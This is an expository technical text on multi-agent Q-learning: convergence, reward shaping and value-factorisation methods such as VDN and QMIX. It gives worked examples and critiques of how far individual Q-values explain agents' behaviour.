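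Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, proved convergence to a Nash equilibrium for two agents in zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. The agents observe only the state and their own rewards, and need not know that they have an opponent. The algorithm keeps a separate estimate of each state's value and updates it more slowly than the Q-values, so the estimated values of future states stay almost constant while the agents adapt to each other's current behaviour. It also uses larger step sizes to update the Q-values of actions that the agent rarely chooses, so that they keep pace with the others.

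Plain Q-learning can cycle between strategies without settling. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whenever one player favours heads, the other learns to exploit this, which gives the first a reason to switch. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the resulting cycles to those of rock-paper-scissors. The reason for a player's move then depends on where in the cycle training stopped.

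Identical-interest games, in which all agents share a reward, are harder to analyse when they have several states. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, proved convergence to an approximate equilibrium for any number of agents that share a reward, and for two agents in a zero-sum game. The error is proportional to the exploration rate. Each agent updates its Q-values fastest, its policy more slowly, and its state values slowest.

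Markov potential games are a broader class in which a single function tracks how much any agent gains by changing its own policy. The main results for these games concern policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest Q-value. Donmez and colleagues also describe Arslan and Yüksel's (2017) decentralised form of Q-learning, which converges in weakly acyclic games, where agents can always reach an equilibrium through some sequence of improvements made by one agent at a time. The agents hold their policies fixed for a while before changing them, so each effective transition rule lasts long enough to learn.

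*Kant-Q* (2026) removes the non-stationarity in another way. In symmetric games, its agents update their Q-values only after steps on which they all chose the same action. These steps come from one unchanging single-agent problem, so the standard convergence proof applies and every agent's Q-table converges. The Q-value of an action is then the return if everyone takes it. In the climbing game, which is not quite symmetric, agents using this rule would compare only the payoffs 11, 7 and 5.

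Neural networks weaken the theoretical guarantees further. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that independent Q-learning has no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium when agents use them and update at the same time.

Independent Q-learning is nevertheless popular because it often works. Matignon and colleagues list successful uses of decentralised learning in robotic arm control, transport by teams of robots and urban traffic control. Independent Q-learning also scales well. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba, 2026) uses it to set the transmission power for ten users with four power levels each. A single network for all users would need about a million outputs, one for each of the 4¹⁰ joint actions, whereas each independent learner needs four.

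However, good results in some tasks are weak evidence of how independent Q-learning will do in the next one. In a grid game from Hu and Wellman (2003), cited in the economics survey, it converged in only 20% of trials, while Nash-Q, which computes equilibria from the values of joint actions, converged in 100%. A later section covers value factorisation, another approach to teams, which trains the agents' functions together.

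### The partner as part of the reason

Even when learning settles on the best outcome, the Q-values depend on the partner. In the simplest game Claus and Boutilier tested, two agents have the same two actions and receive 10 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Independent learners coordinated quickly, settling on each matching pair of actions in about half of the trials. By the end, the Q-values of the actions they settled on had moved towards 10 and the others towards 0.

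Suppose agent A's Q-table ends up with a value of 10 for a0 and 0 for a1. In another run with the same rules and settings, the values could just as well be reversed, so the gap doesn't show that a0 is inherently much better. A plays a0 because B came to play b0, which B did because A was playing a0. The early random choices that led both agents to these actions don't appear in either agent's table.

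A complete explanation of why agent A chose an action must therefore include whom A trained with. To give one, researchers need saved copies of the partners' policies from training and a record of how much the partners explored. They can then recompute the effective transition rule and check whether A's choice would still have been best against a different partner. If they pair A with a B from a separate run, as researchers have done with the pricing agents discussed later, the two will follow different conventions about half the time. When they do, A will earn 0 at every step for an action whose Q-value is 10, at least until it learns again.

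## What do shaped rewards do to Q-values and behaviour?

A Q-table leaves out the influence of changes to the reward, as well as that of training partners. Designers often make these changes because the reward that defines a task can come too rarely or too late to learn from. In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained teams of eleven in simulated football matches of up to 3,000 steps, with a reward only for goals. An untrained team hardly ever scores, so nearly all of its early rewards are 0 and don't distinguish a useful pass from a useless one.

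The usual remedy is a shaped reward, which is the task's reward plus extra terms that guide learning, such as a small bonus for moving the ball forward. If F is the extra reward on a step, the Q-learning update becomes:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + F + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The agent's Q-values now estimate the return of the shaped task, which may not be the task the designer had in mind.

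### When a bonus changes the task

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes two well-known failures of shaped rewards. A football robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated bicycle rider a bonus for moving towards a goal, and it learned to ride in small circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly without reaching the goal.

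The arithmetic behind such failures is simple. Suppose an agent stands between an exit, which pays 5 and ends the episode, and a checkpoint, where a designer has added a bonus of 1 to draw the agent along the right route. The agent can step onto the checkpoint, step off and return, collecting 1 on every second step. At γ = 0.9, doing this for ever is worth

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

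The loop is worth more than the exit's reward of 5, so the agent never leaves. Its Q-values are correct, and "it went to the checkpoint because that had the higher Q-value" is a faithful explanation, but it omits the designer's mistake. Raising the exit's reward to 6 would solve the problem at this discount factor, but not at γ = 0.99, where the same loop is worth about 50.

Even when bonuses and penalties don't create a loop, they make Q-values harder to interpret. *SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) trained up to eight agents to carry items between machines in a simulated factory. Its fullest reward scheme gave 1 for each finished task and subtracted 0.1 per step, 0.2 for operating a machine, 0.1 for leaving the marked paths, 0.4 for a collision and 1 for ignoring an emergency signal. Ignoring discounting, an action gap of 0.4 could mean one collision avoided or four steps saved.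 Learning a separate Q-value for each reward term, as a later section describes, distinguishes the two.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that gives every state a number, for example a higher one the closer the state is to the exit. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then:

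F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted extra rewards along a path that starts in s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, whatever path the agent takes. The correct shaped Q-value is therefore the original one minus the potential of the current state:

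Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, it lowers every Q-value in a state by the same amount. If two actions have original values of 8 and 7 and the state has a potential of 5, the shaped values are 3 and 2. The greedy action and the action gap of 1 stay the same, so a softmax agent at temperature 1 still takes the better action with probability 0.73.

In the checkpoint example, a potential of 1.11 at the checkpoint and 0 elsewhere still gives the agent 1 for stepping on (0.9 × 1.11). But stepping off now gives a reward of −1.11, which is −1 when discounted by one step. The two rewards cancel, so the agent gains nothing from looping and takes the exit.

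A good potential can make learning much faster. In the three-cell column from the first section, the reward took three episodes to affect the value of moving down from the top cell. Suppose the designer sets the potentials of S1, S2 and S3 to 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the best returns available from those cells. Moving down from S1 then gives a shaped reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, while moving up out of the column gives −0.81. The agent needs to try each move only once to learn which is better. Ng and colleagues suggested this choice of potential, but a designer who already knew these values would have little need to train an agent. In practice, the potential is a rough guess, such as the distance to the goal.

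### Conditions that are easy to break

The shaping terms cancel only if they use the same discount factor as the learning algorithm. Ritz and colleagues computed theirs with γ = 1, while most of their agents learned with γ = 0.95. With this mismatch, arriving in a state adds 0.05 × Φ that never cancels, or 0.5 if the potential is 10. They judged the practical effect negligible in their factory. The potential differences were also the agents' entire reward, so there was no separate task reward to which the theorem could apply.

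Shaping can also change which action is best if an episode ends in a state whose potential isn't 0. When an episode stops after N steps, the sum of the shaping rewards has a leftover term, γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the agent ends up. Suppose that on the last step one action gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state with potential 0, while another gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state with potential 3. At γ = 0.9, the shaping adds 2.7 more to the second action than to the first, so the second looks better although its original reward is lower. Forbes and colleagues credit Grześ (2017) with the solution of setting the potential to 0 at the final step of every episode, however the episode ends.

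The potential must also depend on the state and not on the action. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method to potentials of the form Φ(s, a) in 2003, but their agents have to add the potential back to the Q-values before choosing an action. If two actions have original values of 8 and 7 and potentials of 5 and 3, their learned values are 3 and 4, so anyone who reads the greedy action straight from the learned values will pick the second action even though the first is better.

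Other kinds of bonus can be harmless in a particular task, but they are not guaranteed to be harmless in every task. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, show this with a counterexample in which a player can reach a final state directly or by a detour. Suppose the bonuses on the detour are worth 0.4 more than the bonus on the direct route, after discounting. If the task's own reward is 0.2 for going directly and nothing for the detour, the player should go directly, but the bonuses make the detour better by 0.2. With potential-based shaping, the discounted bonuses would always add up to the same total on both routes.

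### What the numbers stop measuring

Potential-based shaping protects the choice of action, but the shaped Q-values are no longer forecasts of the task's return. Take two states with different potentials:

| State | Original Q-values | Φ | Shaped Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 and 7 | 5 | 3 and 2 |
| B | 4 and 1 | 0 | 4 and 1 |

Shaping can give state B a higher value than state A even when A is worth twice as much. Comparisons between agents can fail for the same reason. Two agents with the same expected return of 8 would have Q-values of 3 and 8 if the designer gave the first a potential of 5 and the second none. The differences between an agent's Q-values for actions in the same state are still in units of the task's return, so they are safer to quote than the Q-values themselves.

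The closer the potential Φ is to the best achievable return, the less the level of a Q-value reflects how well the agent is doing. If the two are equal in every state, the Q-values become 0 and −1 in A, and 0 and −3 in B. Every greedy action then has a Q-value of 0, whether the agent is about to win or lose, and a negative value only means that some other action is better. Adding Φ(s) back restores the original scale, so saving the potential function along with the Q-values helps anyone who wants to explain the agent later.

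Even a complete log of rewards may not show that a designer gave the agent hints. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that the starting Q-values can provide the same guidance as shaped rewards. One learner starts with Q-values of 0 and receives shaped rewards. Another receives only the task's reward but starts with each Q-value equal to the potential of its state. Given the same experience, they make the same updates.

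For example, suppose Φ(s) is 5, Φ(s′) is 6, the task's reward is 0, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. The shaped learner starts with Q-values of 0, so its target is 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 0.4 and its Q-value rises from 0 to 0.2. The unshaped learner starts with Q-values equal to Φ, so its target is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and its Q-value rises from 5 to 5.2. The two tables always differ by Φ(s), so the learners behave identically under greedy, ε-greedy or softmax selection.

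### Same equilibria, different behaviour

In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended both results to several agents. They proved that potential-based shaping does not change the set of Nash equilibria, however many of the agents receive it. As in the single-agent case, when the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping lowers the return of every policy of agent i from state s by the same amount, Φᵢ(s), so agent i's best responses stay the same. A Nash equilibrium consists of mutual best responses, so the equilibria stay the same too.

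Lu and colleagues proved the result independently, and added that no other form of shaping based on the current and next state can guarantee it for every game. Each agent may have its own potential, but the conditions on discounting and final states still apply. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012), Devlin and Kudenko showed that the result holds even if the potentials change during training. According to Forbes and colleagues, the match with starting values then no longer holds.

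The theorem doesn't cover which equilibrium the agents reach, or whether they reach one. Suppose two hunters can go after a prey on the left, worth 10, or one on the right, worth 6, and catching either takes both hunters. Going left together and going right together are both equilibria, because a hunter that switches alone catches nothing. If the designer gives a higher potential to cells near the prey on the right, both hunters will tend to try that side first. Each soon learns that going right earns a reward, since the other is usually there, and they may never discover the prey worth 10. A potential that favoured the left could have led them to it.

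The shaping has then determined what the hunters do, but their final Q-values don't show this. Once the potential's effect is subtracted, the values are the same as those of two unshaped hunters that happened to settle on going right. To find out whether the potential mattered, a researcher has to train the hunters many times with and without it and count how often they go each way.

Designers can use this effect deliberately. Devlin and Kudenko note that earlier applications of potential-based shaping had made agents more likely to reach a better equilibrium, but that this depends on a good heuristic. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested shaping in KeepAway, a robot football exercise, with potentials that encouraged players to keep their distance from teammates or take on specific roles. But potential-based shaping can't help in the climbing game from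 the previous section, because that game has only one state and so the extra reward is the same for every action.

The football experiment by Ma and colleagues shows how much behaviour can vary under potentials proven to leave the equilibria unchanged. Their potential was the similarity between a picture of the match and an instruction such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics", as scored by CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. Teams trained with an attacking instruction took more shots and converted more of them, while teams trained with a dribbling instruction completed more passes.

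These teams used MAPPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that gives the agents a shared value estimate during training, so they were not Q-learners. They also trained for only about 28 million steps in a very large game, so their styles may reflect different equilibria or just different stages of unfinished learning. Either way, an explanation of why a team keeps shooting would have to include the instruction, which the players never receive as an input.

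### Difference rewards

Designers also reshape rewards so that each agent's reward depends more on its own actions. When all agents receive one team reward, much of it is unrelated to any particular agent's action. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in policy-gradient methods, teammates' contributions to the reward act as noise in each agent's updates, which slows learning.

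A difference reward, an idea that Ritz and colleagues trace to Wolpert and Tumer (2002), removes much of this noise. It is the team's result minus the result the team would have had if the agent had taken some default action, such as standing still:

Dᵢ = G(all actions) − G(all actions, with agent i's replaced by the default)

Suppose three robots collect 10 items. If robot A had stood still, the team would have collected 6, so A's difference reward is 4. Robots B and C both covered the shelf with the other 6 items, and either could have collected them alone, so each receives 0. The three difference rewards add up to 4 rather than 10. In a hunt worth 10 that needs two hunters, each hunter would receive 10, for a total of 20.

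A Q-value learned from difference rewards therefore estimates what the agent adds given what the others do. An agent that does its job well can have a value near 0 if another agent could do the job in its place. A later section covers using the same comparison to measure contributions after the fact.

In a one-step game, difference rewards don't change which action is best. The subtracted result depends only on the other agents' actions, so subtracting it shifts the rewards for all of agent i's actions equally. For the same reason, difference rewards can't solve every coordination problem. In the climbing game, with a2 as the default action, agent A's average rewards against a randomly acting partner all fall by 3.67, to −10 for a0, −11.33 for a1 and 0 for a2, so A still avoids a0, its part of the best joint action.

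Difference rewards also require knowing what the team would have achieved if the agent had taken a different action. This is easy to compute in a simulator or with a known reward formula, but much harder in a real warehouse.

### Letting a model design the reward

Researchers have recently tried to automate reward design, mostly for agents trained by policy-gradient methods rather than Q-learning. In *MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the multimodal model Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the camera images of two simulated robots at a time and judges which robot is contributing more to the team. A statistical model turns these comparisons into a score for each robot, and the scores, scaled to add up to 1, serve as the potentials.

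With this method, robots passed through a doorway without colliding in 52% of attempts, herded sheep in 68% and collected balls in 46%. Every other method stayed below 50% on each task. Asking the model for scores instead of pairwise comparisons gave worse and less stable results. Gemini's comparisons were right more than 70% of the time when Wang and colleagues checked them against a detailed hand-written reward.

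The potential-based form limits the damage from wrong judgments, which can misdirect learning but shouldn't create a permanent incentive to seek high scores from the judge. It also makes individual rewards hard to interpret. If two robots' scores move from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4, the first robot's extra reward is about −0.1 when there is little discounting. That robot may be doing no worse than before, since its score also falls when the other robot contributes more.

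*TAR2* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) divides a single team reward, given at the end of an episode, among all agents and time steps, using weights that a neural network learns. If the team earns 10, a time step has a weight of 0.2 and an agent's weight within that step is 0.5, the agent receives 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 for that step. In small-scale StarCraft-style battles and simulated football, agents trained this way learned faster and ended with better results than agents trained with two earlier ways of dividing rewards.

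The paper describes the method as consistent with potential-based shaping and therefore as preserving the optimal policy. But weights that add up to 1 don't guarantee this, because an agent receives the team reward plus its own share, and that share can depend on how the agent behaves. If one policy earns the team 10 and the agent a 20% share, the agent collects 10 + 2 = 12. If another earns the team 9 and the agent a 50% share, the agent collects 9 + 4.5 = 13.5, so it gains more by increasing its share than by helping the team. The 2024 version of the work also claims equivalence in its abstract, but its introduction claims only to prove that some class of redistribution functions has the potential-based form, which is easier to defend.

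*ARMS*, by Abboud and Gal (2026), replaces the reward altogether. A network learns a reward for every step by comparing pairs of recorded trajectories, and is trained to rank them in the same order as the original, sparser reward. Abboud and Gal prove that this preserves the Nash equilibria if the new reward ranks every agent's trajectories exactly as the original does and the environment is deterministic.

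The ban on randomness is a serious restriction. Suppose a safe route gives a reward of 5, while a risky one gives 0 or 9 with equal probability, averaging 4.5. Changing the 9 to 20 keeps the order of the three outcomes, but the risky route now averages 10 and is the better choice. Other agents that choose their actions at random create the same problem, even on a grid where every move is deterministic.

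Abboud and Gal tested the method on agents that had to reach a series of goals on a crowded 20 × 20 grid. The original reward was 0.01 for each waypoint on the route, but the experimenters withheld this reward and delivered it every 20 steps. By the end of training, 16 independent learners collected about 2,156 in original reward with the method, compared with 1,307 with a hand-designed potential and 1,213 without shaping.

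However, these high-scoring agents rarely reached their goals. All 16 together reached about one goal in every two test episodes of 256 steps. They had learned to step back and forth, collecting the waypoint reward about half the time, like the agent at the checkpoint. This loop already gave a net gain under the original reward, so a learned reward that ranked trajectories in the same order would not be expected to discourage it. With much more exploration, the 16 agents reached about eight goals per episode, though results varied widely. Abboud and Gal report goal counts only for their own method, so it isn't clear whether the lower-scoring agents were better at the task.

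These methods rely on one shared model to design the reward for all agents. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, 2025) tested giving each agent its own shaping network, which learned from that agent's local observations. Three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. They scored −24.20 on average over three training runs, compared with −23.19 for independent learners without the learned term, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agents trained with MAPPO scored 1.92. Akella concludes that learned rewards cannot replace central coordination.

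The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. It covers one task and one design, and the learned term was not potential-based, so it could have changed the task. The comparison with MAPPO is also doubtful. The environment's own reward consists only of penalties for distance and collisions, so a positive score must include the hand-written bonuses that all three methods received. The MAPPO agents covered an average of 0.27 landmarks, compared with 0.89 for the agents with learned shaping and 0.96 for the independent learners. The experiment is more convincing on the narrower finding that, on this task, giving each agent its own learned reward did not improve on independent learning.

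## What do individual Q-values mean when a team is trained on one reward?

When difference rewards are too hard to compute, the agents have to learn from the team reward alone. Suppose two robots, A and B, each choose once whether to work or wait, and the team receives a reward of 5 for each parcel delivered. When A works, it delivers a parcel 20% of the time. When B works, it delivers one 80% of the time. A's work therefore adds 1 to the team's average reward, and B's adds 4.

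### Independent learners on a team reward

If both robots are independent Q-learners and B always works, A's Q-value for working approaches 5 and its Q-value for waiting approaches 4. The 4 comes entirely from B's work. If B improves until it delivers every time, A's Q-value for waiting rises to 5, even though A still does nothing.

B's luck also affects A's choices. If A's two Q-values start out equal and A tries each action once, A will rate waiting above working about 13% of the time. This happens when B delivers while A waits and neither agent delivers while A works.

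Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call these spurious rewards. The problem gets worse in larger teams.

The opposite approach is a single central learner that chooses every agent's actions. It has to choose among a huge number of joint actions, and Sunehag and colleagues found that it also has a "lazy agent" problem. Once one agent has learned something useful, the other's exploration tends to interfere and lower the team reward, so the second agent learns to do very little. In a football team rewarded for goals, for example, the weaker player may learn not to shoot.

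### Adding the parts up

Value factorisation is a compromise between the two. In the simplest version, value-decomposition networks (VDN), each agent has a function that takes only its own history h and outputs a number for each action. The team's value is the sum of these numbers:

Q_team = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + …

Training compares this sum with the usual target, the team reward plus the discounted highest sum at the next step, and adjusts all the agents' functions together to reduce the error. No agent receives a reward of its own. The highest sum is easy to find because each agent can maximise its own part separately. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains that each agent keeps its own network after training, so it can act without the others.

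Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on seven two-player maze tasks, with ten runs per task, and it did much better than both independent learners and a central learner. In one task, Fetch, players collect items from the far side of a map and bring them back. The team receives a reward of 3 for each pick-up and 5 for each return. When the researchers plotted each player's part of the team value during a game, it generally rose before that player's own pick-ups and returns, even though the reward contained no information about who had earned it.

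### Mixing the parts

A sum is more restrictive than necessary. For agents to act separately, their individual greedy actions only need to form the best joint action:

argmax Q_team(a₁, …, aₙ) = (argmax Q₁(a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(aₙ))

Under the individual-global-max (IGM) condition, the team value is highest when each agent picks the action with its own highest Q-value. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the condition holds whenever raising one agent's Q-value never lowers the team value. Their algorithm, QMIX, combines the agents' Q-values in a mixing network whose weights cannot be negative. Other networks compute those weights from the full state, which is available only during training. After training, the agents don't need the mixing network to choose actions.

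A two-step game shows what the extra flexibility is good for. Agent 1 first chooses which of two games the pair will play. The safe game always pays 7. The other game pays as follows:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1: B | 1 | 8 |

No sum of two individual functions can reproduce this table. The closest fit gives −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5, so the best outcome appears to be worth 6.5 rather than 8. VDN learned a value of 6.51 for it, and agent 1 therefore chose the safe game. QMIX learned the correct value of 8, and agent 1 chose the other game. The VDN agent played safe because its designers chose a formula that could not represent the payoff of 8.

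QMIX has a similar limit when an agent's best action depends on what the other agents do at the same time. In the climbing game, b0 is B's best response to a0 and its worst response to a1, so no mixing network with non-negative weights can represent all the payoffs.

On a set of 14 small StarCraft II battles, QMIX had a higher average win rate than VDN or independent Q-learning. Rashid and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the trained mixing network was almost always close to a weighted sum on the maps they examined. They attribute most of QMIX's advantage to its use of the full state and to an extra layer that makes the weights easier to learn.

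### Why the parts are not individual values

The robots' average rewards really do add up, so VDN can represent them exactly. But it can do so in many ways, including these two:

| | A waits | A works | B waits | B works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot's real contribution | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Add 3 to A, subtract 3 from B | 3 | 4 | −3 | 1 |

Both rows lead to the same choices and give the same team values: 0 if both wait, 1 if only A works, 4 if only B works and 5 if both work. But B looks four times as valuable as A in the first row, and the second row reverses that ratio. More training data cannot determine which row is right, because the training error depends only on the sum.

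The starting values can decide which version the robots end up with. If they store their values in tables, each VDN update adds the same amount to one of A's entries and one of B's, so the difference between A's total and B's total never changes. Suppose the robots try all combinations of actions until the team values are correct. If every entry starts at 0, A ends with 0.75 for waiting and 1.75 for working, and B with −0.75 and 3.25. If A's entries start at 3 and B's still start at 0, A ends with 2.25 and 3.25, and B with −2.25 and 1.75, so A now appears to be the better worker.

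Sunehag and colleagues, who introduced VDN, note that nothing in it forces the parts to be action values for any particular reward. Rashid and colleagues, who introduced QMIX, write that each part is strictly speaking a "utility function" because it does not estimate an expected return by itself, although they call it a value function for simplicity. The explanation "A worked because it expected a return of 4" is therefore unfaithful, even if A's network did output 4.

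The amount shifted between agents can also vary with anything both agents observe, such as the time left in the episode. One agent's utility can then rise steadily while the other's falls, even though neither agent's contribution changes.

The split in Fetch was probably sensible partly because both players used the same network. If two agents share a network and nothing in their inputs identifies them, training cannot add 3 to one agent's function and subtract 3 from the other's. Such offsets can arise when agents have separate networks or identification numbers.

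Even a sensible split of credit between agents may not measure what each one contributed. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes VDN as assigning credit according to how well an agent's state and action predict the team's return. A player who sees a teammate about to return an item can also predict the reward, so that player may get some of the credit for the teammate's action.

Differences between one agent's utilities are more informative. In every version of the robot example, A's action gap is 1 and B's is 4, which is what the team would lose if that robot alone stopped working. These are also the robots' average difference rewards with waiting as the default action. But the gaps measure this loss only if the sum of the agents' utilities fits the task. In the risky game above, the fitted gap is 4 for each agent, while switching from action B to action A lowers the team's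 reward by 7 or 1, depending on what the other agent does.

In QMIX, even the gaps have no fixed unit. If the mixing network multiplied A's utilities by 0.1 and B's by 4, utilities of 0 and 10 for A and 0 and 1 for B would give the same team values as before. To convert a gap back into team return, a researcher needs the mixing network and the full state at that moment, so both are worth saving.

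### Shuffling the agents

If the utilities can't be compared directly, the mixing network's weights might still show how much each agent contributed. In *Contrastive Identity-Aware Learning for Multi-Agent Value Decomposition*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested whether these weights distinguish between agents. They defined an agent's credit as how much the team value changes when that agent's utility rises slightly. They trained a version of QMIX that fed the utilities into the mixing network in a new random order at every training epoch, so the network could not learn to treat a particular agent differently.

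They ran the test on two StarCraft II maps. On one, two large walking machines called colossi face 64 small zerglings. On the other, three stalkers and five zealots face three stalkers and six zealots. The shuffled version won about as often as ordinary QMIX. Liu and colleagues also turned the credits at each time step into a probability distribution over agents and compared the two versions using Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over 30 recorded games. The distributions were similar, and they concluded that QMIX is insensitive to the agents' identities and that its credits may be ambiguous.

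The result is a good reason not to interpret QMIX's mixing weights as a measure of each agent's contribution. That information could still be elsewhere in the system, because shuffling leaves each agent's own network intact, and the agents' utilities can differ even when the mixing network weights them equally. For example, the robots' VDN utilities differ even though a plain sum gives every agent a credit of exactly 1.

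Both measurements also have weaknesses. On the second map, ordinary QMIX's win rate in the paper's main experiments was 38%, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points over five runs, so only a very large effect of shuffling would have been noticeable. The divergence can understate differences between credits because a softmax first turns them into probabilities. Credits of 0.1 and 0.3, for example, become 0.45 and 0.55, nearly an even split even though one credit is three times the other.

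A small game called Turn gives more direct evidence, because we know which agent should get the credit. Two agents take turns eating apples, and fences trap the agent whose turn it isn't. In a sample game, QMIX sometimes gave more credit to the trapped agent.

To fix this, Liu and colleagues add a training term that rewards the mixing network for giving each agent a recognisable pattern of credits over a game. With this term, the two agents' credits in Turn rose alternately, as they should. The win rate rose from 38% to 87% on the map with stalkers and zealots, but fell from 33% to 29% on another map. However, the term only requires the credits to differ between agents, so a network that consistently swapped two agents' credits would satisfy it just as well.

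### Attempts to give the parts a meaning

Other researchers have tried to build factorisations that people can understand. In *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) criticise VDN, QMIX and similar methods for assigning credits that nobody can interpret, and propose computing credits explicitly from a central value estimate. The next two methods keep the factorisation but restrict its form.

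Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *NA²Q*, build the team value from terms that involve only one or two agents:

Q_team = f₀(s) + Σ αᵢ fᵢ(Qᵢ) + Σ αᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(Qᵢ, Qⱼ)

Each f is a small network, and each α is a weight that depends on the state and on summaries of what the agents have observed. A researcher can plot a one-agent term as a curve and a two-agent term as a heat map. Three-agent terms improved performance further, but the researchers left them out because they are harder to visualise.

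NA²Q matched or outperformed nine other methods on most of 12 StarCraft II maps and two food-collecting tasks. The evidence that it is readable comes largely from selected moments. At one point in the food task, two agents had individual weights of 0.02 and 0.03 and a joint weight of 0.10, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the agents had learned to cooperate. In a battle, an agent that ran away from its teammates had a lower contribution than they did.

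They also trained ten models with different random seeds and found that the one-agent curves varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.124. This is useful evidence against the kind of arbitrary shift seen in the robot example, but a curve can be stable without measuring what its label suggests. In a given state, the formula also still lets training move part of a one-agent term into a two-agent term without changing the total, so a large two-agent term doesn't prove that the two agents are cooperating.

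The same experiment shows how easily "contribution" can mislead. In one battle, agent 2 had a high contribution of 1.089 while luring enemies away, a tactic the researchers call essential to winning. Across the ten models, however, most of agent 2's contributions were negative. The researchers suggest that luring enemies got it killed early, and dead agents have low values. So an agent that wins the battle by sacrificing itself would look like a burden for the rest of the game.

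*SHAQ* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) bases its factorisation on the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a group's result (explained in a later section). Its algorithm resembles VDN, except that it multiplies an agent's part by a learned factor whenever the agent takes a non-greedy action. In theory, if all agents act optimally, each receives an equal share of the team value "regardless of their roles". The two robots would each receive 2.5, although B delivers four times as much as A.

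Wang and colleagues also want an agent that contributes nothing to receive 0, which conflicts with equal shares. If an agent's actions make no difference, they are all optimal, so the agent would receive a full share. The theory includes a correction for such agents, but it requires that no correction be negative and that a sum of the corrections with positive weights be 0, so every correction must be 0.

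The evidence for SHAQ's interpretability again comes from single moments. In a hunting game where a capture takes two agents, two hunters making a capture had values of 4.29 and 4.06. Two that stood next to a prey without trying to catch it had 3.29 and 3.12, and two far from any prey had 2.47 and 2.84. The order is plausible, but it doesn't show that SHAQ measures contribution, because an ordinary Q-value would also be higher for a hunter closer to its prey. In a StarCraft II battle, an agent facing away from the enemy had a value of 0.84, which Wang and colleagues count as close to 0. When all agents in that battle acted greedily, SHAQ gave them almost identical values, as the theory predicts, but VDN and QMIX did too.

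Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, avoid much of the problem by keeping the agents' individual rewards where they exist. They argue that it is wasteful to sum these rewards and then try to separate them again. Their method is a policy-gradient algorithm, so it has no utilities to interpret. It uses a graph of which agents can affect each other, and counts a teammate's rewards towards an agent's update only from the first moment the agent's action could have influenced that teammate.

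If the graph is unknown, the algorithm estimates it by predicting each agent's action twice, once from the agent's own state and once with a teammate's current and next states added. If the teammate's states clearly improve the prediction, the action probably affected the teammate.

On six food-collecting tasks, one version of the method scored 0.89, compared with 0.66 for agents that learned only from their own rewards and 0.68 for agents that learned from the team's total. A second version scored 0.85, compared with 0.58 and 0.77. The method brought no improvement on a simplified set of StarCraft battles. These scores measure how well the agents played. The learned graph was almost as useful for training as one based on knowledge of the game, but that doesn't show its individual links are correct.

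The claim that NA²Q and SHAQ are readable rests mainly on examples that the researchers chose and interpreted themselves. A stricter test would use a task in which the experimenters know each agent's rewards but show the learners only the total. Le and Ta's versions of the benchmarks already provide such rewards. Researchers could train a factorised team on the total, compare each agent's part of the team's value with the return from its own rewards, and repeat the training from different starting values to see whether any match holds.

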